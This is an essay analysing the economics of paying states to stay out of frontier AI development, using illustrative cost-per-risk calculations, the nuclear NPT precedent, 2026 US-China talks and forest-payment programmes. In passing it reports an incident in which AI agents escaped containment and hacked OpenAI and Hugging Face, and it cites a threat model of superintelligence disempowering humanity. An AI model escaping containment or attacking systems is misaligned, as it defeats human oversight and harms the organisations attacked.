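# Why inducements for AI restraint are cheapest for the states whose restraint matters least

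## What it means to pay a state to stay out of frontier AI

Most states were never going to build the most advanced AI. Paying a hundred of them to sign an international agreement against building it could therefore cost very little, but it could also leave the danger almost unchanged.

No agreement yet pays a state to stay out of frontier AI, but the idea is old in arms control, where some governments give up a dangerous technology and others give them something in return. People who want to extend the idea to AI worry that a sufficiently capable system could cause a global catastrophe through an accident, misuse, or its makers losing control of it. Each additional country that can build such a system is another place where that could happen, so paying countries not to try looks attractive. Whether the payment is worthwhile depends mostly on which countries accept it.

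*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that would have led the world two years earlier may now fall short of the frontier. *Restraint* is a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI itself. Companies train nearly all of these systems, so the commitment is worth little unless it also binds the firms under the state's jurisdiction. An *inducement* is a benefit offered in return for restraint, such as money, access to AI, chips or a security guarantee. Export bans and threats can also keep a country out, but they are not inducements because they offer nothing in return.

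A state's *frontier odds* are the probability that it would develop frontier AI within a stated period if nobody offered it an inducement not to. The period matters because a country's odds might be close to zero over three years and considerable over twenty. A *minor state* is one with negligible frontier odds, however large or important it is in other ways. A *plausible entrant* is a state that is not now at the frontier but whose odds of reaching it are large enough to matter.

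There is no sharp line between minor states and plausible entrants, but the gap can be wide. Suppose a hundred minor states each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing frontier AI over the next decade. If all of them sign and keep their word, the expected number of new frontier developers falls by 0.01. If one plausible entrant with a 1 in 10 chance does the same, the number falls by 0.1, ten times as much. These figures are invented, and any real country's odds are a matter of judgment, but the plausible entrant would still matter more if either probability were several times too high or too low.

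### Four promises

"Staying out" of frontier AI can mean several things, which discussions of AI treaties easily conflate. A state might promise not to develop frontier AI, which is restraint in the strict sense. It might instead promise to withhold chips and their components, to help enforce the rules against others, or not to host other people's computing. A state can make any one of these promises without the others.

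Hosting is the easiest to confuse with development, since both involve large data centres on a country's soil. The difference is who trains the model. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, puts China's production of AI computing power at around 4% of American production, and writes that most of the computing power China uses comes from US chips that Chinese firms smuggle in or reach remotely. These are rough figures from an opinion column, but if they are close to right, the countries where the rented chips sit have some influence over Chinese AI, even if none of them could train a frontier model of its own. The US government has acted as if this were true. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military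 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A host country could promise never to develop frontier AI and still rent chips to Chinese customers as before.

A state can also promise to restrict sales of the equipment used to make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to make the most advanced processors. A Dutch promise not to sell those machines to certain buyers would constrain the buyers, whereas a promise not to train frontier models would constrain the Netherlands itself. The Dutch government could make either promise and refuse the other.

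A state that promises to help enforce an agreement has to act, whereas the other promises require it to hold back. It might have to admit inspectors, report smuggled chips, apply export controls or join sanctions against a violator. These duties remain a burden for as long as the agreement lasts, and they can put a government at odds with a powerful neighbour. A government might therefore agree quickly to give up frontier development and still bargain hard over inspections.

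An inducement that secures almost no restraint might still secure a different, useful promise, so the payer needs to know which promise it is paying for.

### What a state could be offered

The fullest survey of possible benefits is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It sorts them into three kinds: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Most of the benefit sharing it covers has nothing to do with restraint, but the three kinds work quite differently when used as payment for it.

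Resources include computing power, data, technical talent and information about how to train models. The drawback of offering them in return for staying out of frontier AI is that a country needs the same resources to get in. A government that accepted a large shipment of chips in return for restraint would be more likely to reach the frontier if it later changed its mind, because it would still have the chips. Dennis and colleagues' list of general challenges for benefit sharing includes the related worry that it may spread dangerous capabilities, or sharpen competition in ways that make development less safe.

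Access means letting people use AI systems without building them, through applications, open-source models, or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over the internet. A provider can cut off an API if the recipient breaks its word, so API access suits a conditional bargain better than open-source models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The harder problem is that much of this access is already on sale. Dennis and colleagues observe that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.1 were available in most countries when they wrote, and warn that benefit sharing may be redundant where markets spread the benefits anyway. A government will not give up much for a service its citizens can already buy. Access probably works as an inducement only where it goes beyond what the market offers, for instance through guaranteed capacity or stronger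 models than the public can get.

The third kind is money, which can take the form of cash transfers, equity in AI companies, or a global development fund that draws on company profits or tax revenue. Money doesn't directly provide technical capability, though a government can spend it on chips. A security guarantee fits none of the three kinds, but it may be worth more than any of them to a government that is interested in frontier AI mainly because it fears a rival.

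Dennis and colleagues describe economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination (a country's ability to shape the AI it depends on) as altruistic motives for sharing the benefits of AI. They distinguish these from geopolitical motives, under which a leading state uses benefits to win partners or ties them to compliance with safety rules. The difference shows in practice when the recipient refuses to cooperate. A donor who gives to support development has no reason to stop, but one who is paying for restraint has to stop, or the payment gives the recipient no reason to comply.

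The two purposes also call for different recipients. Dennis and colleagues define low- and middle-income countries as those with a national income per head of $14,005 or less in 2023. Outside the United States and China, they saw companies pursuing frontier capabilities in January 2025 in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which are all well above that threshold. A fund for the poorest countries would therefore go mostly to states with no frontier programme to give up. Directing the money to the states most likely to build frontier AI would mean paying some of the richest countries in the world, which would be hard to defend to voters. Self-determination is even harder to reconcile with restraint, since it calls for more countries to have a hand in building AI, while restraint means fewer countries building the most capable kind.

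None of this is an argument against altruistic sharing, and a donor may want both to help the recipients and to secure their restraint. But it would be a mistake to count development spending as a reduction in catastrophic risk just because the recipients also signed a commitment to stay out of frontier AI.

### The nuclear precedent

The usual model for such a bargain is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons, but they promise not to pass them on or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the members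 able to supply equipment, materials and know-how undertake to cooperate in providing it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the non-nuclear states' accounts of their uranium and plutonium with what they find on site, to verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Where a state has accepted an additional protocol, which the agency introduced in 1997, inspectors also get wider access to look for undeclared activities. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept such inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

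The distinction between developing and hosting also arises under the NPT. Germany and Italy have promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, yet both host American nuclear bombs under NATO arrangements. The United States and its allies hold that this is compatible with the treaty so long as the United States keeps control of the bombs, but a number of other treaty members disagree. Negotiators who wanted an AI treaty to cover hosting would have to include it explicitly.

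The NPT's main inducement, help with a civilian nuclear programme, has the same weakness as an offer of chips. Reactors and trained nuclear engineers can also bring a country nearer to a bomb, which is a large part of why the treaty attached inspections to its promise of help.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, are already at the frontier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months.

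In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower frontier development. Mahmood attributes the shift to an incident in which AI agents escaped containment and hacked OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, to evidence that people had tried to use Anthropic's Claude for bioweapons research, and to growing public anxiety. Concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

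That meeting, a three-day summit in Washington, produced two commitments on AI. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and they agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

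Both commitments are thin. It was unclear what sort of incident would call for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury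 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This is Bessent's description, and a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two governments may not have publicised everything. The Shenzhen talks also included Vladimir Putin and ended with agreements on energy and nuclear risks,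 as Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported.

The "accord" that commentators discussed in November is a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from 29 September and does not include China. Mahmood says it proposes internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits, all for AI developers to carry out, and that it does not legally bind the signatories. Mahmood adds that some American policy hawks would like a similar accord with China, but only after the United States has extended its lead to as much as two years.

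So neither leading state has publicly promised restraint or offered the other an inducement to show it. Washington has relied on withholding chips instead. Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply. Bessent has an interest in making the controls look sound. But if Chinese buyers are passing up chips they can already buy, offering more chips of that grade would not persuade Beijing to show much restraint.

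## How a state's price and the risk it poses both rise with its odds

A government that promises not to build frontier AI gives up its chance of having it. The smaller that chance, the less the government needs to be paid to give it up, and the less danger the payment removes.

### The baseline

Write *p* for a state's frontier odds, *V* for the value it places on reaching the frontier, and *d* for the added chance of a global catastrophe if it gets there. In the simplest case:

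- price of restraint = *p* × *V*
- risk removed = *p* × *d*

A state's price for restraint is the expected value of what it gives up. A 2% chance of something worth $1,000bn is worth $20bn on average, so a risk-neutral government would refuse $19bn to give up that chance and accept $21bn. The risk is calculated the same way. If a state has a 2% chance of reaching the frontier, and reaching it would add 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, its restraint lowers that chance by 2% of 5 points, or 0.1 of a point.

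Dividing the price by the risk removed gives the buyer's cost per percentage point. The odds appear in both formulas and cancel, which leaves *V*/*d*. Take three imaginary states that differ only in their odds, with *V* at $1,000bn and *d* at 5 points for each:

| Frontier odds | Price | Risk removed (percentage points) | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1bn | 0.005 | $200bn |
| 2% | $20bn | 0.1 | $200bn |
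| 20% | $200bn | 1 | $200bn |

The state with 20% odds charges 200 times as much as a state with 0.1% odds, and its restraint removes 200 times as much risk. On these assumptions, a buyer gets the same reduction in risk per dollar from either state. With $200bn, the buyer could pay the 20% state or 200 different states with odds of 0.1%, and would remove about one percentage point of risk either way.

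The same algebra applies in conservation economics, where governments pay landowners not to clear forest. In *The Role of Deforestation Risk and Calibrated Compensation in Designing Payments*, Alix-Garcia, de Janvry and Sadoulet simulated payments to *ejidos*, Mexican communities that hold forest in common. In their risk-based scheme, an ejido receives the income it gives up on the hectares it would otherwise have cleared, and the public keeps the environmental benefits of those hectares. The risk of clearing affects the payment and the benefit equally, so if all of an ejido's forest is of one kind, the ratio between them doesn't depend on the risk.

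Alix-Garcia and colleagues also call it a waste of money to pay for forest that nobody is about to clear. Their criticism applies to programmes that pay a flat rate per hectare whatever the risk. Paying in proportion to the risk avoids this waste, because the payment is zero where there is no risk.

Paying $200bn to cut the risk by one percentage point breaks even for a buyer who would lose $20,000bn if a catastrophe happened. A buyer who would lose less should pay none of the three states, and one who would lose more could reasonably pay all of them. The formula gives only the least a state would accept, so the buyer may have to pay more. Alix-Garcia and colleagues point out that in the forest case, bargaining power decides where the payment falls between the owner's minimum and the full value of the benefit.

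Governments don't reason this neatly, and none has published a figure for *V*. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a similar method for ranking what signatories would want from an agreement's exit conditions. The method treats the most important nations as rational actors and quantifies their beliefs about the risks of AI, its benefits, and their own chances of winning the race to develop it.

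### A fixed cost for every state

Some burdens of a deal don't depend on a state's odds. Diplomats have to negotiate it, inspectors have to check compliance, and the government loses some sovereignty by letting them in. It makes little difference who bears these burdens at first, because a state that bears them will ask for that much more. Wünscher, Engel and Wunder (2008), in *Spatial targeting of payments for environmental services*, treat Costa Rican landowners the same way. The least an owner will accept is the forgone income plus the costs of protecting the forest and arranging the contract.

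Suppose the fixed cost is $2bn per state. The 0.1% state then costs $3bn in total, and its restraint still removes only 0.005 of a point, so the cost per point triples to $600bn. The cost per point rises to $220bn for the 2% state and barely changes for the 20% state, at $202bn. The state with the lowest total cost now has the highest cost per point, because the fixed cost is two-thirds of its total, compared with about 1% for the 20% state.

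A state's restraint can be a poor purchase even when the state asks nothing for it. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, gives the example of Saint Lucia, which would have complied with a ban on nuclear weapons even if it had had to pay to do so. If the 0.1% state likewise asked nothing, the $2bn fixed cost alone would still come to $400bn per point, about twice what the buyer pays for the 20% state.

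The $2bn figure is invented, and it is probably too high for a very small state. Negotiation costs less when many states sign one text, which is why Verdier has the nuclear powers use a single treaty for the states that are easiest to satisfy. Inspection is harder to share between states, but inspectors can do less where there is less to find, as nuclear inspectors already do. Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that a non-nuclear state with minimal quantities of nuclear material, and none in a nuclear facility, may conclude a small quantities protocol, which suspends some of the usual safeguards to lighten the burden. On 30 June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had such a protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

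The agency applies the same logic to states with more to inspect. It estimates how long a state would need to complete each path to a weapon, and sorts the paths into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. It checks short paths, and paths that use more sensitive material, more often and more intensively. If an AI agreement could similarly cut the fixed cost for the 0.1% state from $2bn to $100m, that state's cost per point would fall to $220bn, the same as for the 2% state with the full $2bn. The objection to paying the minor state would then largely disappear.

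A buyer can save only so much on inspections. Thirteen of the 99 states still have an older version of the protocol, which suspends both their duty to give an initial report on all their nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out verification there. The agency says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for those states. A buyer who cut AI inspections this far would get a very cheap promise but have no good way of telling whether the state was keeping it.

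A state may also refuse the inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that each join an agreement only if cooperation, minus the burden of monitoring, is better for them than an unrestricted race. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a country gains 1.5 units from cooperating and loses 27 units for each finding per month that the monitoring is designed to produce. It will therefore accept at most 1.5/27 findings per month, or about one every 18 months. Closer monitoring would require an inducement. A minor state that stands to gain little from the agreement would accept less monitoring, and might need to be paid to allow inspections even if it would give up frontier AI without payment.

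The fixed cost discussed so far makes small purchases worse, but another fixed sum, the money a state saves by not trying to build frontier AI, has the opposite effect. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models states that try to buy out one another's nuclear programmes. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* explains that the buyer can insist on better terms because the other side would have to spend something to carry out its threat. According to Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a summary of the same line of work, a state that finds the weapon too costly to be worth building gets no concessions.

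Entering frontier AI is expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026 and puts its capital cost at $3–5bn. Suppose each imaginary state must spend $4bn to try. The 0.1% state would be spending $4bn for a prospect worth $1bn, so a sensible government wouldn't try. Its real odds would then be zero, and its promise would remove no risk. The 2% state would ask for $16bn instead of $20bn. With the $2bn fixed cost included, the buyer would pay $180bn per point, compared with $198bn for the 20% state.

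This reverses part of the earlier ranking, since the 2% state is now a better purchase than the 20% state. The reversal happens whenever a state saves more by staying out than the deal costs to run. The best purchases are then states for which trying is only just worthwhile, while those slightly below that point would not try anyway and so have no restraint to sell. I would not put much weight on the exact ordering, though, because a serious programme costs far more than one cluster, and a state with 20% odds probably got them by planning to spend much more than a state with 2%.

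### What a government believes about its chances

A government sets its price by what it believes its odds to be, but the risk depends on its actual odds, so the formulas need a separate number for each. If *q* is the government's estimate and *p* is its actual odds, the price is *q* × *V* and the risk removed is still *p* × *d*. Fixed costs aside, the cost per point becomes *V*/*d* multiplied by *q*/*p*.

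Suppose the government of the 0.1% state believes its odds are 1%. It will ask for $10bn, and with the $2bn fixed cost the buyer would pay $2,400bn per point. That is a terrible deal, at four times the price if the government had judged its odds correctly. If a 20% state thinks its odds are only 10%, it will settle for $100bn, and the buyer would get a very good deal at $102bn per point, including the fixed cost.

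A state that badly underestimates its odds can ask a low price even though it poses a high risk. If a state with 2% odds believed they were 0.05%, it would ask for $500m, half as much as the state with 0.1% odds, although its restraint would remove 20 times the risk.

There are some signs that overconfidence is the more common mistake, though they are weak evidence of what governments privately believe. Over 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with dedicated investment in their own computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete AI sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues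 that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. But a government may publish a strategy for using AI well, or for training a modest model in the national language, without expecting to reach the frontier.

Rising costs are a better reason to expect overconfidence, at least in governments that formed their views a few years ago. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a budget that would have paid for a frontier run three years ago would now pay for about a fortieth of one. A government that hasn't updated its plans would overrate its odds and ask too much for its restraint. These are outside estimates, though, and a country whose researchers found a much cheaper method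 could spend less than the trend implies.

Underconfidence is harder to document, but a government that thinks only of its own research programme might overlook a private company on its territory that is making rapid progress. A buyer who noticed the company first could buy that country's restraint for far less than it was worth, although a generous offer might alert the government to the company's progress.

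The buyer has to estimate the odds too, and its estimate depends heavily on how it defines the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a training-compute threshold from a Californian law. By that measure, only two jurisdictions hosted frontier developers on 30 July 2026, and Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both fell short. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a broader Epoch AI sample of 164 "frontier models" released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and everyone else 17. So the rest of the world had produced none of the frontier models by the narrow definition and about a tenth by the broad one. A buyer who used the broad definition to price a state's restraint and the narrow one to count the risk removed could pay a lot for a very small reduction in risk.

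Rough estimates may still be better than none. In the Mexican simulations, choosing ejidos by environmental benefit per dollar, with perfect knowledge of how much forest each would clear, produced more than four times the benefit per dollar of a flat payment. When Alix-Garcia and colleagues instead predicted clearing from easily observed characteristics, the benefit per dollar was still at least twice that of a flat payment. But they had data on clearing from hundreds of communities. Only two countries host frontier developers by the strict definition, so there is very little experience to use in estimating any other country's odds.

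When the buyer and a minor state disagree about the state's chances, the buyer can often wait. If the state's odds really are 0.1%, the delay adds almost nothing to the risk, and the government may lower its estimate once it has tried to pay for the chips. Waiting for a state with 20% odds to lower an inflated estimate would be much more dangerous.

### When the prize or the danger differs

The three imaginary states value the frontier equally and would be equally dangerous there, but real states would differ in both respects. Before fixed costs, the cost per point is *V*/*d*, so a state's restraint is a better purchase the more dangerous the state would be at the frontier and the less it wants to get there.

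Carelessness can make even a minor state worth paying. Suppose the 0.1% state would skip most safety testing, and so would add 15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe instead of 5. Its price stays at $1bn, because the government doesn't charge more for the harm it might do to others. With the $2bn fixed cost, the cost per point falls from $600bn to $200bn, slightly below that of the careful 20% state. A buyer should be a little suspicious of this result, because a government that is careless about safety may also fail to keep its promises.

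Prestige, by contrast, raises a state's price without raising the risk it poses. The World Economic Forum observes that a country's ability to build and use AI is becoming a source of international standing. A government that wants a national frontier model for this reason values it more, but the model is no more dangerous than one wanted for economic growth. If prestige doubled *V* for the 2% state, the price would double to $40bn with no change in the risk removed. The buyer might do better to offer prestige in another form, such as a prominent role in the body that runs the agreement, which could be worth a lot to the state and cost the buyer little.

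A rival can raise both a state's price and the risk it poses. In Verdier's nuclear model, the payment a state requires rises one for one with the intensity of its local rivalry, and falls one for one with the cost of building the weapon and with the penalty for staying outside the treaty. Rivalry should raise the price of restraint in AI too, by an amount that depends on whether the rival is also stopping. But a government that is racing a neighbour may also rush its developers through testing, which raises *d*. If *V* and *d* both doubled, the state would charge twice as much to remove twice the risk, so paying it would be as good value as before.

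Some governments fear the technology themselves, which lowers their price. Suppose the 20% state's government believes a catastrophe would cost its own country $10,000bn. Reaching the frontier would add 5 points to the chance of that loss, which takes $500bn off the $1,000bn the frontier was worth. The price halves to $100bn, and the buyer pays $102bn per point, including the fixed cost. Paying a worried entrant is about as good a deal as paying one that underrates its odds, provided its worries had not already led it to slow down or take more care.

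Public worry is easier to find among states without a frontier developer. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and a Finnish minister said that a United Nations (UN) summit in Barbados in November had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Leaders can call for control of other countries' models without promising to restrain their own. Still, it seems likely that governments like these would accept restraint for little or nothing, and that their restraint would remove little or no risk.

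Odds and value are not independent, and this complication could damage the baseline most. A government that badly wants frontier AI will spend more on it, which raises its odds, so states with high odds will tend to have a high *V* as well. Suppose the 20% state reached those odds because it values the frontier at $3,000bn. Its price is now $600bn, and with the fixed cost the buyer pays $602bn per point, almost exactly what it pays per point for the 0.1% state.

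The claim that minor states are the cheapest to pay is now stronger, since the 20% state charges 600 times as much as the 0.1% state for removing 200 times the risk. But the case that they are a bad purchase is weaker, because the main alternative is now just as expensive per point. The 2% state, if it still values the frontier at $1,000bn, costs $220bn per point and is the best value of the three. I suspect something like this is fairly common, and that the most determined entrants are often poor value even though their restraint matters a great deal. That would be a reason to look closely at states with moderate odds and moderate ambitions.

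### Counting signatures

Signatures are easier to count than odds are to estimate, so a treaty's sponsors will be tempted to judge it by how many states have joined. In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers gain the same amount from each state that disarms, so they sign up the states that are cheap to satisfy, negotiate extra terms with those in the middle, and leave out the most expensive. Valuing every state equally is a reasonable simplification in a model of how treaties and side deals fit together, but a buyer of AI restraint who did the same would sign up the minor states and give up on the plausible entrants.

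With a budget of $202bn and a fixed cost of $2bn per state, a buyer could sign up the original state, which has odds of 20%, and remove one percentage point of risk. It could instead sign up 67 states with odds of 0.1%, at $3bn each, and remove about a third of a point.

Dozens of governments might well agree to stay out of frontier AI if a buyer offered them a basic level of computing power in return. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported a proposal by participants at the UN summit in Barbados for governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries this access through shared regional pools of GPUs. This was a request for help with development, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the opportunity to build AI on its own terms. But the request was modest compared with a frontier cluster.

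The US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to take land out of production, made this mistake before 1992 by choosing land mainly on cost. Wu, Zilberman and Babcock note that this approach maximises the amount of land acquired, regardless of its environmental value. According to Babcock, Lakshminarayan and Wu, the loss from choosing on cost alone depends mainly on how much costs and benefits vary and how closely they are correlated. In the baseline for AI they are perfectly correlated, so a buyer who starts with the cheapest states loses nothing. If each deal also has a fixed cost, that buyer starts with the states that offer the least benefit for the money.

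A payment programme can also be popular without changing much behaviour. In 2006 one regional office of Costa Rica's forest payment programme received applications for about 12,000 hectares, when it had money for 2,000. Yet Wünscher and colleagues cite an estimate that, without payment, owners would have cleared only 0.08% of the forest under contract each year. Owners who never intended to clear their land have every reason to apply. Ordóñez, Murguia and colleagues (2023) found that the programme was still not enrolling a disproportionate share of properties at high risk of clearing, and calculated that choosing land by that risk could cut the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide from $71 to $41.

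Better selection has limits when every candidate is low-risk. Wünscher and colleagues found that ideal targeting could at best double the programme's additionality, which would still be small because few forests in Costa Rica were in much danger. On the plots they studied, the chance of clearing over five years ranged only from about 2% to 7%. A buyer who chose carefully among a hundred minor states would have the same problem.

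A simple improvement would be to add up the signatories' odds of reaching the frontier instead of counting the signatories. The 67 minor states would then score 0.067 and the single 20% state would score 0.2, which ranks the two purchases correctly as long as the states would be about equally dangerous at the frontier.

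## Why the value of one state's restraint depends on the others and on time

If one of the leaders, the United States or China, creates a dangerous system next year, a follower that would have created the same danger five years later prevents very little by staying out. Adding up odds leaves this out because it treats each state as if no other state were building frontier AI.

### When somebody else gets there first

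In the earlier example, the 2% state removed 0.1 of a percentage point of risk by staying out, on the assumption that nobody else would create the danger. Write *r* for the chance that the leaders create the same danger first, in the cases where the state would have reached the frontier:

- risk removed = *p* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

The state's restraint removes only 0.01 of a point if the leaders get there first in 90% of those cases, but the full 0.1 if they have stopped and stay stopped.

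The state's price need not fall when the value of its restraint does. A government may still want its own frontier model after an American company has built one, because the company or its government might refuse to share. If the price stays at $20bn and the fixed cost at $2bn, the buyer pays $2,200bn per point while the leaders are racing and $220bn once they have stopped. The price could rise after they stop, since the state would then have a chance of being alone at the frontier. But even if that tripled the value of reaching the frontier, and the price with it, the buyer would pay $620bn per point, less than a third of the cost during the race.

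This reasoning applies to dangers that arise once, when somebody first creates a particular kind of system. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worry most about one such danger, that an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks would permanently disempower humanity. If the first such system did that, restraint by whoever would have built the second would make little difference. They distinguish this danger from misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, wars triggered by AI, and police-state oppression, all of which they think humanity could probably survive.

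Some of these other dangers grow with every additional holder. Each new developer has its own safeguards that may fail and its own model files that someone may steal, even if the leaders got there first. Suppose that, of the 5 points the state would add at the frontier, 3 arise once and 2 arise with each new holder. While the leaders race, the 2% state's restraint then removes 2% of 2.3 points, or 0.046 points.

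| How the 5 points arise | Risk removed while leaders race | Risk removed once leaders have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All at first creation | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 at first creation, 2 with each holder | 0.046 | 0.1 |
| All with each holder | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A buyer who mainly fears the first superintelligence should therefore concentrate on the leaders, while one who mainly fears theft and misuse has some reason to pay followers even during the race. But the risk of misuse doesn't always grow with the number of holders. If a leader has already released a model that helps people make pathogens and that anyone can download, a similar model from another country adds little risk.

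### How much time each promise buys

If the danger is a one-time event, a leader's restraint may only postpone it until the next developer catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years.

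If these figures are right, the value of each state's promise depends on which other states have made one. American restraint alone gains six months. Chinese restraint alone gains nothing, because the Americans are ahead, but combined with American restraint it adds perhaps another 18 months. A third country's restraint gains no time until both leaders have stopped, and then it gains only the gap between that country and the fourth. If the fourth is six months behind the third, paying only the third gains six months.

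The six-month estimate still looks about right. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The two-year estimate is less certain. It relies on past trends in how each country's models compare, and followers may have caught up partly by learning from the leaders' new releases, which would stop if the leaders held back. Scher and colleagues also say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, so a follower that drew level might still be some way from the worst danger. They want a halt that could last decades, so two years would be very little for their purposes, though it might be enough for a government that only wanted time to test one generation of models properly.

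Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and plans for outsiders with "much less but non-negligible capability" to develop frontier AI. Finke intends this assumption to be pessimistic and thinks every state able to house frontier development would probably join, because AI developed anywhere could endanger the signatories and they would put pressure on the rest. But while the assumption covers France, Britain and Canada, which are in NATO, it leaves out South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, which are also serious candidates for frontier development.

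The outsiders' odds would probably also rise once the leaders stopped, because the frontier would no longer be moving away from them. If the 2% state's odds rose to 10%, its restraint would remove 0.5 points of risk instead of 0.1. The price of that restraint would rise to $100bn, so the cost per point would hardly change, but leaving the state out of the agreement would be five times as dangerous.

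### Who could reach the frontier next

Many influential countries are not plausible entrants to frontier AI development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or regulation. A large market gives a government influence over OpenAI, but not the ability to train a model itself.

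South Korea probably has the strongest record of building AI models after the United States and China. Brookings, citing the Korean science ministry, reports eight "notable" Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, and four more Korean models in the first half of 2026. The ministry has an interest in publicising these numbers, and a notable model need not be a frontier one. Brookings judges that the Korean models are not on par with the best American and Chinese systems.

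Japan's Noetra project has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, roughly a quarter of the 100,000 in a standard frontier cluster. It mainly aims to develop AI for robots and industry. France has Mistral, but it increasingly sells computing capacity and hosts other developers' models. Canada has Cohere. Britain has the researchers, but Google bought its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, in 2014. The UAE has capital and energy, but the think tank Chatham House says it has given up its hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI.

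On the 2026 evidence, these six are the most plausible entrants, though according to most assessments none of them could probably catch up alone. Brookings contrasts the more than $700bn that five American companies may invest in 2026 with the European Union's tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories". The EU is offering up to €10bn of public money and hopes to attract at least €20bn of private investment. Chatham House thinks even the EU as a whole will not become a frontier leader.

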